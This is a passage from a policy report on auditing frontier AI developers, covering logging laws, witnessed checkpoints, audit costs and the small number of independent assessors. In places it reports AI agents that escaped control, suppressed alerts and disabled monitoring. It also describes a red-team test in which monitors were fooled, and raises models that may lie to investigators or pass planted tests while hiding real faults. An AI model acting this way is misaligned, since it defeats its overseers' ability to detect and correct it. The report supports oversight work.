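Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, supports the bill as a step forward but objects that oversight begins too late because the bill requires neither records made at the time of events nor truly independent verification. The objection about records is well founded, since a verifier with full access in April cannot recover a message the release team deleted in March. The investigators at OpenAI had similar trouble with missing times and erased message boards. Congress could fix this at little expense by requiring developers to log release decisions as they make them and send regular checkpoints to outside witnesses.

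Verifiers might also be protected from liability for their mistakes. A June draft behind the bill would have included such a shield and required audits twice a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. If Congress adopts the shield, it should not protect a verifier that failed to do the work.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive supports compulsory outside reviews. Large developers may also welcome the federal bill because, according to Obernolte's office, it would create one national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules. A developer with $1 billion in revenue would have to undergo the yearly audit in Illinois but would fall below the federal bill's threshold for a permanent verifier. If the federal law replaced the state one, companies of that size might face weaker checks than they do now.

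### The European Union's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and follow how it operates. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result.

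Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. If a dispute about a decision made on 5 March reached court in October, both could lawfully have deleted its log in September, unless the system's purpose or another law required longer storage.

These logs record what a system did, so they would not show who approved its release. The technical documentation that the Act also requires comes closer to showing this, because it must include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years. These reports would help an investigator with the March dispute if the product were a high-risk system. But the provider writes and stores the reports itself, so it could replace one with a new version bearing the old date.

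The Act requires high-risk systems to resist tampering by unauthorised third parties, but the provider is not a third party to its own system. An ordinary log that the provider can edit therefore appears to satisfy Article 12. Authorities can ask for the logs, and breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Under a separate power, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This is the closest the Act comes to a compulsory outside audit of a frontier developer, but it happens only if the Commission decides to use the power.

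The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Technical standards could still strengthen the vague logging duty. European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. If the Commission accepts the final version, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The international bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025. An ISO standard doesn't create that presumption by itself, but customers can require compliance with it in their contracts. Either standard would be a natural place to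 require that someone outside the company hold a recent hash of the log.

### What the White House Accord leaves to the companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

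Each company therefore ultimately decides how much its auditor sees, how long it keeps its records and what it publishes. None of the three commitments requires a witness or a tamper-resistant log, though a demanding auditor could ask for both.

A voluntary promise can gain some legal force once a company advertises it. Many consumer protection laws forbid misleading statements, and the Illinois Act bars large developers from making materially false statements about compliance with their own safety frameworks. A company that told customers an outsider had audited its controls, when the auditor had seen almost nothing, could face a lawsuit over that statement, even though nobody could sue it for breaking the Accord.

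### Insurers, customers and investors

An insurer can make an audit a condition of cover. Some insurers have instead started to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. An insurer that uses these clauses could offer to restore the cover for companies with a recent audit.

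Insurance discounts alone are unlikely to pay for much auditing. Suppose a policy pays out $100 million and the insurer estimates a 2% chance of a full claim each year, for an expected cost of $2 million. If an audit convinces the insurer that the chance is 1.5%, the expected cost falls by $500,000, and the insurer has no reason to offer a larger discount. A developer would probably not accept months of interviews and file searches for that sum. An insurer that threatens to refuse cover altogether has more influence, but only over companies that need insurance to sign contracts or raise money.

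Cloud companies routinely buy SOC 2 reports, in which accountants examine security controls, because banks and other large customers ask for them before signing a contract, not because a law requires them. A bank could likewise refuse to use a model unless the developer names its witnesses, sends them checkpoints on a fixed schedule and lets an auditor trace release approvals. Small customers mostly have to accept the developer's standard terms, but they would also benefit if the developer kept one log for all customers.

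Investors have the most influence just before they hand over money, when they can make an audit a condition of the investment and ask for the full report. Once they have invested, bad news lowers the value of their own shares, so they have less reason to want the findings published and are a poor choice as the audit's only reader.

### What a court can demand

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His office alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public, and it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports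 OpenAI had published (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

The suit could cover decisions that the August investigation left out. In a US civil case, each side can demand documents and written answers from the other and question witnesses under oath. Bonta's lawyers could ask who approved the restart of OpenAI's evaluations on 7 July and what that person knew about the outage three days earlier. The judge would decide whether to grant any request from OpenAI to narrow the state's demands, protect legally privileged messages or keep trade secrets out of public view.

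*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the attorney general's office had already sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in October. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta referred to "80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (AFP, 2026). The count comes from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can yet say how complete it is. Anthropic's search for similar incidents missed one, which came to light only after METR asked for more transcripts.

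A court can compel OpenAI to hand over records but cannot recover events that nobody logged. According to the Associated Press, Bonta noted that OpenAI had itself reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so during an incident, the logs of it may have gaps. Courts can punish a company that destroys relevant evidence, for example by letting a jury assume that the missing material was damaging, but only if the judge knows the evidence existed. Witnessed checkpoints would help show that it existed, and would also help an honest company show that it had changed nothing after the subpoena arrived.

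The financial penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total for each defendant would be $200,000 if each of the 80 incidents counted once, but $2.5 billion if the court counted a million misleading statements to consumers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices.

Those changes could include an outside monitor, although it is too early to say whether the state will get one. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 over its diesel software, it had to accept an independent monitor for three years. A similar arrangement would give an outsider a firmer right of access than any of OpenAI's voluntary pilots do. Pennsylvania's attorney general has joined a coalition demanding transparency from OpenAI about the July attack.

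### How New York City's audit duty failed

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, an audit law for hiring software, since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 / 30, or 0.8. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

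For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its software does that. If it concludes that a manager always has the final say, it can publish nothing, and outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or in breach. Publishing a bad ratio may also lead to a discrimination lawsuit, whereas the fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

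The city did little to resolve the doubt. In a 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants can't easily complain about a tool they haven't been told about, and when state auditors placed test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

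Illinois has avoided part of this problem. From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. The state will therefore have a short list of companies that owe an audit, and an official could quickly check which of them have published one. Judging the quality of the audits will take much more work. Repeating a sample of the auditors' tests exposed the false pollution readings in Gujarat and the missed violations in New York, but the Act's audit provisions do not assign anyone to do this.

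## Estimating the people, time and money needed

Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, so auditors capable of doing them will be needed. Witnessing and auditing need separate budgets because software does nearly all of a witness's work, while people do most of an auditor's. The estimates below rest on stated assumptions, so readers can replace any figure and recalculate.

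### What a witness costs

Suppose a witness serves 4,000 logs, each with up to a million entries, and that operators and witnesses sign with ML-DSA-44, the quantum-resistant method that *tlog checkpoint* recommends for logs. The figure of 4,000 comes from a list used by Google's staging witness. The list's name suggests a limit of 4,000 logs and 10 requests a second. A cosignature made with ML-DSA-44 takes up about 2,400 bytes, compared with 76 for the older kind shown in *tlog cosignature*, another C2SP specification.

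Each exchange between log and witness is then about 10 KB, including the consistency proof and connection overhead. Archiving the checkpoint and its cosignature takes about 7 KB.

| Each log sends a checkpoint | Requests per second | Signatures a year | Data transferred a year | Archive added a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 0.05 | 1.5 million | 15 GB | 10 GB |
| Once an hour | 1.1 | 35 million | 350 GB | 245 GB |
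| Every ten minutes | 6.7 | 210 million | 2.1 TB | 1.5 TB |
| Every minute | 67 | 2.1 billion | 21 TB | 15 TB |

A year of hourly checkpoints from 4,000 companies would fit on a laptop. Only the last row of the table exceeds 10 requests a second. Governance logs also suit the protocol, since *tlog witness* describes witnesses as designed for large numbers of rarely active logs.

Uptime is harder to provide than storage. Geomys aims to keep its production certificate logs available 99.9% of the time, which allows about nine hours of failure a year. Software pages its staff if a checkpoint is more than five seconds old, according to *The Tuscolo Static CT log*. Its staging witness has no such alert. A governance log can tolerate less uptime from each witness because it needs only a quorum. If ten witnesses are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, at least eight will be available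 for all but about one hour a year. Readers can check a witness's record with Geomys' public *Witness Uptime Monitoring* service, which sends a test checkpoint and verifies that a fresh, valid signature comes back.

Protecting the signing key takes more thought. Many organisations keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages but never releases the key. Möller (2025) points out in *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* that an attacker who takes over the computer attached to the device can still have it sign anything. He proposes a programmable device that enforces its own rules about what it signs. A witness's device could, for example, refuse to sign any checkpoint smaller than the last.

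A witness also has to stay in service for years, which depends on someone continuing to pay. One company, Mullvad VPN, pays for the work on Sigsum, so a change in its plans could affect the whole project. Good documentation would make it easier for another organisation to take over. Tillitis, which runs one of Sigsum's witnesses, publishes a description of its operations and key management, along with an audit log. Routine upkeep needs people too. According to transparency.dev, the volunteers in an early witness network had trouble keeping their software and lists of logs up to date.

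A rough budget for one witness might be $70,000 a year: $50,000 for a quarter of an engineer's time, $5,000 for hosting and $15,000 for a security review. Split among 4,000 operators with one log each, that is $17.50 per operator, or $175 for ten witnesses. If only 100 operators joined, each would pay $7,000 a year for ten witnesses, which is still little for a company that sells AI to banks. Adding three engineers so that someone is always on call would raise one witness's budget to about $670,000.

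### What an audit costs

Suppose an operator made 10,000 routine decisions last year, along with 60 releases and waivers. The auditor examines all 60 and a random sample of 299 routine decisions, which gives a 95% chance of finding a breach if at least 1% of the routine decisions broke policy. The auditor also picks 299 events from outside lists, such as a laboratory's list of reports, and looks for them in the log. A second reviewer repeats a fifth of this work.

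Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a copy of a METR job advertisement, lists a salary range of $285,548 to $503,116. Adding 30% to the midpoint for an employer's other costs gives a labour cost of about $513,000 per person a year, or $320 an hour over 1,600 working hours.

| Work | Items | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine decisions | 299 | 45 minutes | 224 |
| Releases and waivers | 60 | 16 hours | 960 |
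| Events from outside lists | 299 | 20 minutes | 100 |
| Repeating a fifth of the work above | | | 257 |
| Planning, interviews, testing controls and writing the report | | | 800 |
| **Total** | | | **2,341** |

Four reviewers would need about 17 weeks, and the audit would cost about $750,000. These estimates depend mainly on how long the releases and waivers take to review. Doubling that time would add about $370,000 to the cost, while doubling the time for routine decisions would add about $86,000.

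Recent work inside AI companies gives some idea of whether the total is realistic. The person-weeks below assume that everyone worked full-time.

| Work | People and time | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring of its agents | One person for three weeks | 3 |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring | Two people for three weeks | 6 |
| METR's study of the pace of AI development at Anthropic | Four people for 11 weeks | 44 |
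| The estimated audit | Four people for 17 weeks | 67 |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | Six people for four months | About 104 |

None of the completed projects traced approvals, so they support the overall scale of the estimate but not its individual rows.

If ten frontier developers each needed such an audit every year, 15 full-time reviewers could do the work. Auditing 4,000 operators that use AI systems would take about 5,900 reviewers and $3 billion a year, though many operators are small and would need much less. Ten witnesses could serve all 4,000 operators for $700,000 a year. It therefore makes sense to require witnessing widely and reserve full audits for developers and for operators whose mistakes could do serious harm.

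### When each record is a long transcript

The estimate of 45 minutes for a routine decision assumes a short entry with a few supporting documents. Some transcripts of AI agents run to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read a 3-million-token transcript, assuming about three-quarters of a word per token.

An AI model could search the transcripts first, and a person could then check the passages it found. The last column below is based on the model searching every transcript 12 times, at $5 per million tokens, and the person spending two hours on each transcript.

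| | Short entries | Transcripts read by people | Transcripts searched by AI, then checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time per routine decision | 45 minutes | 150 hours | 2 hours |
| Hours for the whole audit | 2,341 | 55,892 | 2,789 |
| Cost of labour | $750,000 | $17.9 million | $890,000 |
| Cost of AI use | None | None | $54,000 |

AI use might cost more than this. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack received about $400,000 of free AI use for about 1,300 transcripts. At that rate, 299 transcripts would cost $92,000. Even so, using AI to read the transcripts lowers the audit's price from one almost nobody would pay to about a quarter more than the price of an audit of short entries.

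The saving depends on the model finding the right passages. Auditors can measure how often it does by planting faults, as a regulator could to test verifiers. They alter copies of some records, file a hash of the list of alterations with a witness, and then run the searches. Filing the hash first prevents them from later dropping faults that the model missed from the list.

Suppose the auditors plant 60 faults and the model finds 51, or 85%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 92%. If people then confirm 17 real faults among the passages the model flagged, an 85% rate suggests there were probably about 20 in all, so the model missed about three. The auditors should also count the passages it flagged wrongly, because people have to spend time reviewing each one.

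This works only if the planted faults resemble the real ones. A model may easily spot a changed date and still miss a deleted reply, as the AI readers in the *Hearsay* experiment tended to do. Auditors should therefore plant several kinds of fault and report a separate rate for each.

They should also have people read a random sample of what the model did not flag. The 299 transcripts contain nearly 90,000 passages of 10,000 tokens, and a person can read one passage in half an hour. Reading 299 unflagged passages would take about 150 hours. If none contained a fault, this would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all unflagged passages do. That could still leave almost 900 faulty passages, so this check can expose a badly designed search but cannot rule out a rare, serious fault.

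An AI reader's results also depend on what it is given to read. In the test at Anthropic, a METR researcher posed as a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR reports that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Auditors should therefore ask for agents' written reasoning as well as records of their actions.

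### Using a model made by the audited company

The investigators at OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. Even an honest model made by the audited company might share a weakness with the company's agents that makes their behaviour look normal to it. Planted faults are only a partial safeguard, since a model that recognises a test could report every planted fault but not the real ones. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools for observing these systems as critical to security.

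A rival developer's model would remove the direct conflict, but few companies would let an auditor send their private transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, avoids both problems because the auditor can run it on its own machines or on isolated ones at the company. It may be worse at reading transcripts, but the auditor can measure how much worse by planting faults. The auditor could also have both models read the same sample and send any disagreement to a person.

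METR uses free tokens from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator that builds its methods around free access to a developer's model becomes dependent on that developer, and may be unable to afford those methods if the developer withdraws free access. Audit budgets should include the full price of AI use, even when a company provides it free.

### How many assessors there are

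METR, the best-known independent assessor, is small. Its website names 27 technical staff, and CNBC puts its full-time workforce at fewer than 50. In October 2024 it was due to receive about $17 million through a group of donors, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 it announced roughly $71 million in commitments, enough to employ its present technical staff for about five years at $513,000 per person per year.

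AVERI, Brundage's institute, had raised $7.5 million at launch and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. It has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, but METR does not accept them from employees of frontier developers. Apollo Research and Transluce are also small organisations. Apollo's team at OpenAI cannot take on another full-time assessment until its four months there end.

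Commercial assessors are growing faster. CNBC reports that Vals AI, which tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Accenture and Anthropic plan to invest at least $2 billion over five years, about 28 times METR's commitments.

METR, AVERI and Vals AI together have, or plan to have, fewer than 100 staff. The leading AI developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. The Big Four accounting firms employ roughly 1.5 million people worldwide, although many of them give tax or business advice rather than doing audits.

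### Whether people or access are scarcer

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in an interview cited in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* that METR had struggled to hire enough researchers even though it had raised substantial funds. METR had around 35 employees at the time. Its salaries of up to $503,000 fit her account, since it competes with AI developers for the same people. But in its report on March to June 2026, METR described strong interest from candidates and said it had hired "excellent researchers", including some from top doctoral programmes. Both accounts could be true if METR found good recruits but still needed many more.

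The evidence on access comes mainly from projects that had enough skilled people but too little freedom. One is METR's November assessment at OpenAI, which was narrower than METR had proposed. In a post quoted by thezvi, Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week OpenAI dismissed him, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements to their access.

Assessors may not be able to share the evidence they are given. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers studied Anthropic's pace of development, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from their study. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown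 Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Hiring more researchers at METR would not have helped readers outside Anthropic check the redacted evidence.

A company can give auditors more access much faster than anyone can train a new auditor. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It has also given up the right to block METR's publications, though it can ask for redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

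Access appears to limit outside audits more than staffing does at most developers today. If other developers copied Anthropic's terms, staffing would quickly become the tighter limit. Six researchers at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would total 36, more than METR's whole technical staff.

### Training more auditors

An audit of a governance log doesn't need AI specialists for every task. A financial auditor can compare an approval with login records, write to a laboratory or check whether an outside event appears in the log. If financial auditors did the routine checks, the checks against outside lists and half the work on releases and waivers, the estimated hours for specialists would fall from 2,341 to about 1,376. The specialists could then concentrate on rerunning safety tests and judging whether the tests were any good.

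Accountants commonly spend about three years in supervised practice before they qualify. AI auditors could train similarly, by joining experienced teams and repeating parts of finished audits. Developers would have to let trainees see confidential material, which their current terms rarely allow. Without that access, trainees could practice on realistic but invented company records with known faults.

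Shared tools can save new firms months of work. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a large scale, and says at least one government unit uses it. But a bug in a shared tool may affect every firm that uses it, so a second team repeating an audit should use different software for at least part of its work.

Accreditation is harder because the science is unsettled. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. An exam for auditors could still test established skills, such as drawing a fair sample, verifying a checkpoint or tracing an approval, but a general certificate in "AI safety auditing" would cover skills that no one can yet test.

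### The risk that a few firms dominate

Anthropic has in effect started its own accreditation scheme. According to UA.News, it sorts outside assessors into three levels, with only METR at the highest. Assessors at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. The company being assessed therefore decides which assessors gain the experience and reputation that other developers will look for. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* refers to METR's "monopoly on trust".

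METR has earned much of that trust through its published work, but relying on one organisation is risky. METR now works inside OpenAI and Anthropic, so a serious leak or a badly mistaken report could interrupt outside checks at both companies.

The shortage of people also makes conflicts of interest more likely. Ryan Greenblatt took part in the August investigation at OpenAI as Redwood's chief scientist and now appears on METR's staff list, so two apparently separate assessors may draw on the same few experts. Mother Jones notes that Ajeya Cotra, another investigator, is married to Paul Christiano, who was on OpenAI's board by November. Neither fact shows that anyone was biased, but having more qualified people would make it easier to choose investigators without such ties.

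Developers could also buy their assessors. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four assessors OpenAI named in November, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. An accreditation scheme should end a firm's approval to assess a developer as soon as either side opens talks about a sale.

Financial auditing shows how hard it is to reverse market concentration, since the Big Four audit nearly all the largest listed companies in the United States and Britain. France requires companies that publish consolidated accounts to appoint two auditors, which helps smaller firms gain experience with large clients. AI regulators could adopt the same rule early, pairing an established assessor with a new one. If the new firm repeated a fifth of the work in the estimated audit, its share of the direct testing would cost about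 $82,000.
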